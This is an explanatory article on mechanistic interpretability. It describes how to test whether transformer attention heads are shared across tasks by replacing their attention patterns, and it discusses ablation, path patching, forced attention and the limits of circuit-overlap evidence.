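# Testing whether attention heads are shared across tasks by replacing their attention

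## What is replaced inside an attention head

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 144 heads, and Llama-3B, a later one from Meta, has 672. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have spent several years assigning roles to individual heads, mostly on one task at a time.

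Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the last step of two seemingly unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium to largely the same attention heads, including 15.14 (layer 15, head 14) and 16.15. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence about Matthew and Robert, then "Robert gave a ring to", and should continue with "Matthew". In Colored Objects, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and should give the colour of the pencil.

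Head 15.14 may not do the same job in both tasks. Each task ends with the model copying a word from earlier in the text, but the model must first identify that word. In one task it does this by ruling out the repeated name, and in the other by matching an object to its colour. The head could therefore copy in the same way in both tasks while different signals determine where it reads.

To test whether two tasks share an attention head, an experimenter can replace the head's attention pattern, which determines where it reads, with one that follows an explicit rule, and then check which tasks the model can still do. If the model can still do both under the same rule, that is some evidence for the shared-head hypothesis, the claim that one head performs the same operation in two or more tasks. The result also bears somewhat on whether the head is a module, meaning a part with one definable operation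 that can be changed or reused without changing the rest. How much the result can show depends on exactly what the experimenter replaced.

### From text to attention pattern

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Attention runs over tokens, so anyone who writes a rule in terms of words has to map it onto tokens.

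Each token position $i$ has a vector $x_i$ of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. A standard layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

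$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

(Models also normalise $x_i$ before this step, which the equations here leave out.) How much position $i$ reads from position $j$ depends on the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. The head divides it by the square root of $d$, the length of the key vector, and puts all the scores for position $i$ through a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

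$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Its weights are positive, and each row sums to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because in models such as GPT-2 a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The head then uses row $i$ to average the values, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the average into the vector $o_i$ that the head adds to the residual stream:

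$$z_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The last expression separates the head's routing from its value-output path. The routing is $A$, which determines where position $i$ reads from. The value-output path is the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head takes from a position and in what form it arrives. This product is the same for every pair of positions.

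In trained one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because of the separation, such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Once "in" or "at" attends to "keep", the value-output path delivers the same content to either word.

### What changes when another pattern takes the place of A

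Suppose the model runs as usual up to the head in question, and the experimenter then discards $A$ and puts in a matrix $P$ whose rows also sum to 1. The head's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j (P_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

For example, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on "Matthew" and 0.1 on "Robert" at the end of the sentence about the ring (the numbers are invented). If $P$ puts all the weight on "Matthew", the output gains a tenth of what the head copies from "Matthew" and loses a tenth of what it copies from "Robert". If the two positions had nearly the same value vectors, the replacement would barely change the output, even if the two attention patterns looked very different. Because the original and replacement weights each sum to 1, the replacement also preserves anything that all the value vectors have in common.

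The bigger change is to how earlier layers influence the head. They normally do so through its queries, keys and values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Queries and keys affect the output only through $A$. When $P$ replaces $A$, the model can still compute them, but the head doesn't use them, so anything earlier heads wrote to steer its attention no longer affects where it attends. Each value $v_j$ still comes from the full residual stream at position $j$, including everything earlier layers added there. Later layers receive the altered output and recompute their own attention patterns from it.

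Experimenters can check their code by setting $P$ equal to the $A$ they recorded on the same text, which should leave the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use this operation, which they call freezing the attention patterns, to justify studying routing and content separately. Ignoring normalisation, holding every pattern fixed in a model without MLPs makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens, because the attention softmax was the only nonlinear step.

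Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes both the head's routing and its content by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The choice affects comparisons with $P$ because zero ablation also deletes the common part of the values, which a replaced pattern keeps. A replacement can therefore outperform zero ablation even if none of its routing is right.

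Activation patching overwrites a head's output with the output that the same head produced on a different text. For example, to find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one can save activations from "The Louvre is in", insert them one component at a time, and see which ones push the answer from Rome towards Paris. A patched output contains the other text's routing and content already multiplied together, so patching the whole output cannot show which of the two caused the change.

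Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results about whether a component matters. If either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, inserting the right activation into one restores the behaviour, but removing one does no harm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that every single patch can flip a decision that no single ablation flips. A researcher who picks a shared head by patching should therefore confirm by ablation that each task needs it, because if removing the head does no harm, a replacement has no damage to repair.

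Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the experiments that undermined the practice of explaining a model by plotting $A$. In some of them, researchers changed attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same. That result argues for intervening rather than relying on plots, but it also complicates replacement, because a model may still perform a task under $P$ even though $P$ is nothing like the rule the head had learned.

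### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Heads usually depend on one another. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains after replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted input. The best-understood circuit in language models has two heads.

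If token A is followed by B in a text and A later appears again (A B … A), a model that has detected the repetition should predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two kinds of attention head produce this prediction. A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends from each position to the one just before it, so at B's position it reads from A and adds information about A to B's residual stream. An induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys partly from that information. Its query at the second A therefore matches the key at B's position. The induction head attends there, and its value-output path copies B, making B more likely as the next token. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same steps lead from the second "cat" to "sat".

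The replacement pattern for the previous-token head has $P_{i,i-1} = 1$ and every other entry zero, except that the first position has to read from itself. In the pattern for the induction head, position $i$ puts its weight on any position $j$ whose preceding token is the same as token $i$.

Often no such position exists, but the row of attention weights must still sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained induction heads attend to the first token in that case and in effect do nothing. Heads often default to certain tokens whose value vectors are small. A hand-written rule needs a similar default. If it spread the weight evenly instead, the head would add an average of the value vectors of all earlier tokens at positions where it originally added almost nothing.

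The pair also shows the effect of bypassing a head's queries and keys. If an experimenter forces the induction head to attend from the second A to B, the previous-token head's contribution to the keys no longer affects it, and it would still read from B's position even if the previous-token head were ablated. The forced pattern replaces the matching step, so the model itself does only the copying. If the experimenter instead replaces the previous-token head's pattern, the induction head still computes its own queries and keys, partly from what the altered head wrote. If the replacement rule is slightly off, the error shows up one step later, when the induction head attends to the wrong place.

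Olsson and colleagues argue that, in larger models, induction heads that complete exact repeats also complete patterns whose tokens are only similar, such as a word and its translation, though they call much of their evidence for large models correlational. A rule that requires an exact match could therefore do well on repeated strings and fail on a task that depends on matching similar tokens.

### Three ways to supply the pattern

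The simplest way to choose $P$ is forced attention, in which the experimenter sets the attention weights by hand for each text. The experimenter can use information that the model has not yet computed, including the position of the right answer. For the sentence about the ring, they can put a weight of 1 on "Matthew". All the learned weights stay the same, and only the head's own routing is replaced. A good result shows that the value-output path delivers something useful from the chosen position. It does not show whether any general rule would have found that position, since a person chose it.

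In program replacement, code computes the attention pattern from the input text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return a full attention matrix, which they inserted in place of the learned one during the forward pass. The learned value and output matrices are again kept. Unlike forced attention, program replacement requires code that finds the right positions in sentences its writer never saw, so it tests a hypothesis about routing that could turn out to be wrong.

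Such a program reads the text and has no access to the residual stream, so it must reconstruct anything that earlier layers would have supplied. It may also use information that the head lacked. For example, the programs of Hayes and colleagues could call standard language-processing libraries, whose grammatical parses may contain information that no earlier layer had computed.

A compiled head has weights that someone constructed to carry out a written algorithm. A previous-token head shows how this can work. Suppose the residual stream contains, for each position $i$, the pair of numbers $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, as it does with sinusoidal position embeddings. Choose $W_Q$ so that it passes the pair on unchanged, and $W_K$ so that it rotates the pair by the angle $\omega$. The score is then

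$$q_i \cdot k_j = \cos\big(\omega (i - j - 1)\big)$$

which is greatest at $j = i - 1$, the previous position. One frequency $\omega$ would give high scores again at regular distances, so the construction sums over several, and scaling the weights up pushes the softmax towards a single 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that a rotation of this kind can select any relative offset.

A compiled head computes its attention pattern from the residual stream, with the softmax in place, so earlier layers can again affect its queries and keys. This makes it a closer substitute for a learned head, but also more fragile. For example, a compiled induction head needs an earlier head to have written the previous token's identity in a form that the new $W_K$ can extract.

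Replacing only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keeps the head's learned value-output path, so the test still concerns routing. If the experimenter also replaces $W_V$ and $W_O$, nothing of the original head is left and the test covers its whole operation. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Overwriting $A$ in such a model affects a single head, but editing $W_K$ changes the routing of every head in the group.

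## Choosing the heads and tasks, and stating the hypothesis

The claim that two tasks share an attention head can mean at least four things, each adding to the one before. Replacing the attention pattern tests only part of the claim, so experimenters should say in advance which meaning they are testing and what result would count against it.

### Four versions of the claim

The weakest version of the hypothesis is shared importance, meaning the model needs the head for both tasks. Ablating the head should then lower performance on each task clearly more than ablating comparable heads does. If the model does one of the tasks just as well without the head, the claim fails for that pair of tasks, unless later components have made up for the missing head (self-repair).

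Shared routing also requires that a single rule determine where the head reads in both tasks. That is, one function $f$ takes a text and returns an attention pattern $P = f(\text{text})$, and the model can still do both tasks with $P$ in place of $A$. The function needs some restriction, because code that checks whether a text mentions colours and then applies one of two unrelated rules would pass on both tasks but describe two operations. If a rule works on one task and fails on the other, it isn't the shared rule, though another rule might still cover both. However, an experimenter who keeps rewriting the rule until something fits is no longer testing the claim.

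A rule can also describe a head's attention correctly without matching how the model computes it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced what makes heads attend where they do in indirect object identification. Their method splits the matrix that combines a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into separate directions and estimates how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions until the head's attention to a chosen token falls below a threshold. They found that the same components were involved across four languages, but the signals causing the attention were often specific to one language. A program that attends to the name that occurs only once might reproduce the head's pattern in all four. That would support shared routing as a description of where the head attends,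 but leave open whether the model computes that attention in one way or several.

Shared content is the further claim that the head copies the same kind of information in both tasks. The head may copy different information even though $W_O W_V$ is the same matrix whatever the text, because the matrix may pick up different parts of the residual stream, such as a word's identity in one task and its position in the other. To test this, an experimenter can force the head to attend to a chosen word and calculate how much the head's output adds to that word's logit, the model's raw score for it as the next token. If the output raises the logit in one task and lowers it in the other, the head is not copying the same content.

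The strongest version of the hypothesis is shared use, which adds that the head's output affects the answer through the same later components in both tasks. The output could instead feed directly into the final prediction in one task and mainly affect a later head's attention in the other. Shared use would then be false, even if the weaker versions were true.

Replacing a head's attention pattern mainly tests whether the tasks share routing, because a model could follow the same attention rule in both tasks but use the head's output differently in each.

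### Finding candidate heads

Path patching measures how much one head affects one later point in the model along the direct route between them. It needs two prompts that differ only in the information under study. For the sentence about Matthew, Robert and the ring, the clean prompt ends "Robert gave a ring to" and the corrupted prompt ends "Matthew gave a ring to", so the right answer changes from Matthew to Robert. The experimenter picks a sender, the head being studied, and a receiver, such as the final output or the query of a later head.

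1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the corrupted prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved clean outputs, so that the change cannot spread through them, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, insert only the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it run normally. The fall in the logit of "Matthew" relative to "Robert" is the effect of that path.

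Experimenters must also choose whether to hold the MLPs fixed in the middle step. If they let the MLPs recompute, the effect they measure includes paths through the MLPs. Ordinary activation patching lets the change spread through every later layer, so a head can score highly without contributing to the output directly.

Path patching finds the heads that write the answer when the receiver is the final output. The experimenter can then make the queries of those heads the receiver and look for earlier heads that affect those queries. Doing this on two tasks produces a list of heads that may matter in both, and comparing the receivers is a way to test whether the tasks share their use of these heads.

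A list of candidate heads still needs checking. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used path patching on a spatial reasoning task and found that only a few heads, mostly in layers 21 to 28, had much effect. The study then compared ablating the top-ranked heads with ablating random ones before examining what the heads attended to.

Path patching needs separate runs for every head, so researchers who want to score all components at once often use gradients. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the basic formula. For a component $c$ with output $a_c(x)$ on the clean prompt and $a_c(x')$ on the corrupted one, the score is

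$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

where $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient measures how $L$ responds to a tiny change in the component's output, and the formula extrapolates from that to the whole change. This goes wrong where the gradient happens to be close to zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

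Another method, relevance patching (RelP), uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns as constants. This matters for a study of routing because a previous-token head that affects the answer only by changing where an induction head attends should get no credit under RelP. The modified gradient cannot pass through the induction head's keys.

*Causal Head Gating* learns a soft gate for each head from ordinary next-token prediction, so it needs no paired prompts. It classifies each head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant. The interfering category is useful because some of the studies below found that a head can look like part of a circuit yet make the model worse at the task.

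Candidate heads should be confirmed by ablating them on fresh prompts, however they were found. For example, *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how much more they attended to a target value than to distractors, ablated the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts, and kept eight. It then used 256 more prompts to compare those eight with control heads from the same layers and key-value groups. The controls were matched to the eight on how selectively they attended and how large their outputs were, without considering how much harm removing them did. Removing the eight heads did much more harm than removing the controls.

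### Why overlap between circuits is weak evidence

Researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks by counting the components that appear in both. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in one of their circuits also appeared in the other. Such a count may include heads that are necessary for almost everything the model does.

Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Their five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. The components kept on at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero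 and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts from every task.

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit does no more harm than ablating the circuit of some other task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks as the components. The average gaps, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

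| Circuit made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Ablating the circuit for addition hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions did, as long as the circuits consisted of whole components. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave component gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain the result. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was within about a point of zero.

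MLP blocks account for much of this. Under EAP-IG, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit of this size has about 24 components, so every task's circuit contained nearly the same blocks. Removing almost all of a model's MLP blocks would hurt performance on nearly any task. The gap was still small in the Llama and Qwen models, where heads made up between half and three-quarters of each circuit. But the ablations removed heads and MLP blocks together, so they don't show how task-specific the heads are on their own.

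Llama-3.2-3B shows the imbalance most clearly. Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in all six of its task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all those in the model, and only three were heads. They ran 16 prompts from each task through the model and recorded where the three heads attended from the last position:

- Head 4.10 put 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.
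- Head 9.21 divided its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt, where it favoured the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks.
- Head 15.18 put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, including 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in indirect object identification.

Head 15.18 is an attractive candidate for a replacement test, but "attend to the tokens that matter for the task" is not yet a rule that code could follow. Someone would first have to explain how to find those tokens without being told the task. By contrast, a program that always attends to the first token would reproduce most of head 4.10's pattern on all six tasks. The model would probably pass the test with this replacement, but that would be weak evidence of any interesting shared operation.

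Li and Subramani suggest that training may lead models to develop operations that serve many behaviours, and they don't conclude that reuse is an artefact. They also suggest that in-context learning probably works because a model can apply the same retrieval steps to new material. On that view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake. The tasks also relied on partly different components. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in addition's circuit that weren't in the other task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks needed several steps, so the results could differ for larger models or harder tasks.

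The amount of overlap also depends on how the researcher extracts the circuits. Li and Subramani measured it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, lower than the average of 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem in models they trained to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' ten top-ranked heads overlapped heavily when a fixed procedure broke ties between equally scored heads, but far less when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes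 close to chance. A researcher who selects a shared head from two lists should therefore check that it stays on both under another extraction method and another way of breaking ties.

### Why the attention profile is not enough

Another way to pick a shared head is to look for one that attends to the relevant word in both tasks. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this approach on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. Xu selected heads by their attention, ablated them, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

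In one task, the model reads a text such as "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and should continue with the right city, Paris. (The names here are invented.) Xu selected the five Pythia heads that attended most to the right city from the final position. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five also raised accuracy. The five heads attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of them were mainly attention sinks.

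Filtering out the attention sinks solved the problem in Pythia but not in OLMo. All five heads Xu selected in OLMo were also mainly attention sinks, yet ablating three of them one at a time hurt the model. Xu concludes that researchers should ablate each candidate head individually, because neither a head's attention nor the effect of ablating the whole group shows which heads help.

Labels from standard tests don't transfer reliably between tasks either. In Xu's greater-than task, the model must complete a span of years with a later year than the starting year. Removing five heads lowered Pythia's score by 68.6 points, while removing random heads didn't lower it. One of those five was a strong induction head on repeated strings, but the model's strongest induction head was not among them.

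Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, reached a similar result by comparing models with people. The task was to continue abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of people doing the task, and identified "novelty heads", which attend to the distinctive element (in this example, the answer itself), as people's eyes do. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads did less harm on average than removing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing about as many random heads typically took it below 50%.

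Almost half of all heads matched the novelty profile closely enough to count, so the category was loose and a few of the heads in it could still be important. But the study makes it hard to argue that a head contributes to an answer just because it attends to the answer.

Causal checks can mislead as well. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that passed three common checks. Ablating the head hurt performance on the task, a simple classifier could read information about the task from the head's output, and restoring the original output reversed the harm. Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt asking for one operation into a matched prompt asking for another, to see whether the model would switch operations. The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts about arithmetic, comparison,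 digits, dates and times.

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, head 0.0 mattered for adding and subtracting times. Restoring its output on the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. This doesn't show that the operation moved, because the control, whose source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The head's output carried something general about its source prompt and nothing specific to addition. In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the earlier checks, and all eight failed this one.

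Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and doesn't claim that no head would pass. The method did recover task information that researchers already knew how to move, but only in easier settings, such as a prompt with no competing instruction. The failures don't refute shared routing, since a head that always followed one rule would still write whatever its own prompt contained. Quirke does show that a head can pass the usual checks while its role remains unknown, and that the addition result would have looked like a success without a matched control.

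### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should differ in surface form, because a head may matter to two tasks only because they share a format. Under RelP, Li and Subramani's three multiple-choice tasks had some of the most similar circuits, even though one asked about colours and the other two about science. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads using prompts that varied only the number and order of two symbols. Ablating those heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on a task in ordinary language that asked which state had more reports supporting it. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The selected heads therefore matter to both tasks despite the large difference in form, though this doesn't show what rule they follow.

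The experimenter also needs a reason to predict the same rule in both tasks, and should write the rule down before running the replacement, precisely enough that the test could show it to be wrong. The simple induction rule from the previous section attends to any position whose preceding token matches the current one. It works on strings of random tokens that repeat exactly, provided no token occurs twice within the string. But in the text about Anna and Ben, both cities follow the word "in", so the rule divides its weight equally between Paris and Rome. A rule that also matched the name would put its weight on Paris. The task about cities is needed to distinguish between these two rules, because they give the same attention on repeated strings.

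Ablation must do enough damage on every task where the experimenter expects the rule to work. Otherwise the recovery score, which is the share of the lost performance that a replacement restores, is not meaningful. Boolean logic was a poor task for some of Li and Subramani's models because they were already close to chance before ablation and had little performance to lose. Accuracy can also understate the damage. When Xu ablated the heads selected for greater-than in OLMo, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the average logit advantage of correct years over wrong ones fell by about 2, from a baseline of 5. Experimenters should therefore record logits as well as accuracy.

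The damage should also exceed what matched heads cause. In OLMo, removing five random heads from the first layer lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points on continuing sequences such as days of the week, so a large loss from a head in that layer is weak evidence of what that particular head does.

Finally, the experimenter should include at least one task that they predict does not use the rule, to check whether the heads' effect is specific to tasks that do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 Small for their effect on a copying task. On new prompts, ablating them had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads. The study also measured their effect on arithmetic, and the difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, well within the range that random heads produced. The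 experiment therefore showed that the heads mattered for copying, but couldn't show that their effect was specific to it.

For a replacement test, the most useful task of this kind is one where the model depends on the head but the experimenter expects the head to read from somewhere other than where the rule specifies. Ablating the head should then hurt performance, and applying the rule should not restore it. If the rule does restore performance, the replacement may be helping for a reason unrelated to the rule, such as restoring a constant part of the head's output. A task where the model doesn't depend on the head is less informative, though it can show whether the replacement itself does harm.

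Xu's results for OLMoE suggest three tasks that nearly meet these requirements. Ablating the model's eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on greater-than, 57.6 on continuing sequences and 37.6 on matching people to cities. The tasks look different, and the predicted rule is to attend to the previous token. Xu ablated these heads as a group and didn't replace their attention patterns, so an experimenter would first have to check whether any single head matters in all three tasks. They would also need a task to which the rule doesn't apply. Indirect object identification wouldn't work, because removing the same heads raised accuracy by 26 points, and they may well have been attending to the previous token in that task too.

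## Forcing a head to attend to chosen tokens

Forced attention is the easiest replacement to try because it doesn't require a general rule. The conclusions it supports depend on where the attention weights came from and whether the experimenter inserts them before or after the softmax.

### The procedure and a small example

1. Pick the head and the reading position, which is the row of the attention pattern to change. If the task has a one-word answer, this is usually the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.
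2. Write the new row, with weights that sum to 1 and zeros for every token after the reading position.
3. Run the model up to the head and let it compute its own scores and softmax. Then overwrite the row before the head uses it to average the values.
4. Let the model recompute everything after the head as usual.
5. Compare the answer with the one the model gives on the same text without the change.

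If the model generates several tokens, the experimenter also has to decide whether to force the head's attention at every step or only while the model processes the prompt.

Suppose the head can see three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 10, and its learned weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its output is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.5$$

Moving all the weight to the second token gives 4, and splitting it evenly between the last two gives 7.

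The alternative is to change the scores before the softmax. Adding a number $b_j$ to the score of token $j$ turns the learned weights into

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\, e^{b_j}}{\sum_m A_{im}\, e^{b_m}}$$

The division renormalises the row, so raising one token's weight lowers all the others in proportion. A mask is the extreme case, with $b_j = -\infty$. It removes a token completely and shares out its weight among the rest. In the example:

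| Change | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Overwrite: all on the second token | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Overwrite: even split over the last two | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |
| Add 2.3 to the second token's score | 0.25, 0.71, 0.04 | 3.46 |
| Mask the second token | 0.875, 0, 0.125 | 2.125 |
| Mask the first token | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 6 |

When a bias is added to a token's attention score, the resulting weight still depends on the head's original weights. Adding 2.3 multiplies a token's weight by about ten before renormalisation, which raises the second token's weight from 0.2 to 0.71 but would raise a weight of 0.001 only to about 0.01. The same bias can therefore redirect the head on one text and do almost nothing on another. This makes a bias suitable for nudging a model, but a poor test of a hypothesis that specifies exactly where the head attends.

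Masking the first token changes the output by 3.5, more than deleting the head's output does (2.5). This is because the first token had most of the weight but a small value, and renormalising moved that weight onto tokens with large values. Setting a weight to zero after the softmax avoids this, but the attention weights then no longer sum to 1. Zeroing the second token's weight this way changes the output by 1.7, which combines the effects of a change in routing and a partial ablation.

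### Choosing the target by hand

Forcing a head to attend to chosen tokens tests its value-output path and what the rest of the model does with the result. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) uses this method to study how models report changes to their own internal states. The prompt lists ten labelled words. As the model reads them, the experimenters either do nothing or add a vector associated with a concept to the residual stream at one of the words, without changing the text. The model must then give the label of the altered word, or answer "none" if no word was altered.

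The three models named the right word on 44% to 66% of altered trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten words would give 10%. Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that worked well on separate prompts, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the heads that determine which label the model gives. For each head, they replaced its output at the last position with its output from an unaltered run and measured the loss of accuracy. One or two heads in a single layer stood out in each model, and they call these router heads. When the researchers altered a word, these heads attended more to the token just after it, not to the word itself, so forcing them to attend to the altered word would have targeted the wrong token.

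For the forced-attention test, Zou and colleagues altered one word and put all of the router heads' attention from the last position on the token after a different word. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of words, with 3,000 trials per pair under each labelling. The models answered as follows:

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word chosen for the router heads | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
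| Word with the added vector | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Another word | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| "None" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

When Qwen named a word at all, it named the chosen one about 94% of the time, even though nobody had altered that word. The router heads must have passed on something that identifies a position in the list, whether or not the word there was altered. For Qwen and LLaMA, the effect was just as strong in the three of six labellings that used shuffled labels, so the heads weren't relying on a fixed link between, say, the fourth place and the label 3. Zou and colleagues had picked the heads using only digits in their normal order, so the other five labellings tested the heads on new formats.

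The results are weaker for Gemma, which named the altered word more often than the chosen one when digits or number words were in their normal order. Other components therefore probably also carry the location. The "none" answers have a different cause, a separate group of heads in earlier layers that affects whether the model reports any change. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, and the forced attention was not applied to them.

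### Taking the pattern from another run

In pattern patching, an experimenter records the head's attention pattern in one run and inserts it into another run, which keeps its own value vectors. This tests whether a difference between the two runs comes from where the head attends. Unlike an attention row written by hand, the inserted pattern is always one that the head produced.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and feed the output of each pass into the next. The prompt gives a starting node, a number of steps and a list of arrows between ten nodes. The model must follow the arrows for that many steps and name the node it reaches. The models had two layers with four heads each and ran six loops to follow eight arrows.

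Wu and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained two small linear maps to adjust the state entering an extra seventh loop. One map makes the model move one node past its answer, and the other makes it move two. In the first model they studied, the one-node map worked 99.6% of the time and the two-node map 98.2%. The same frozen layers produced both moves, which left open how the maps changed the computation inside those layers.

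Wu and colleagues ran the extra loop with each map on the same prompt and swapped the attention patterns of all four second-layer heads at every position. Inserting the two-step patterns into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three models, chosen because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one node and sometimes by two. In the first model alone, the shares after the swaps were 45.4% and 60.9%, respectively. The second layer's attention patterns therefore determine whether the answer advances by one step or two most of the time, but they don't always override the information carried by the values and the first layer.

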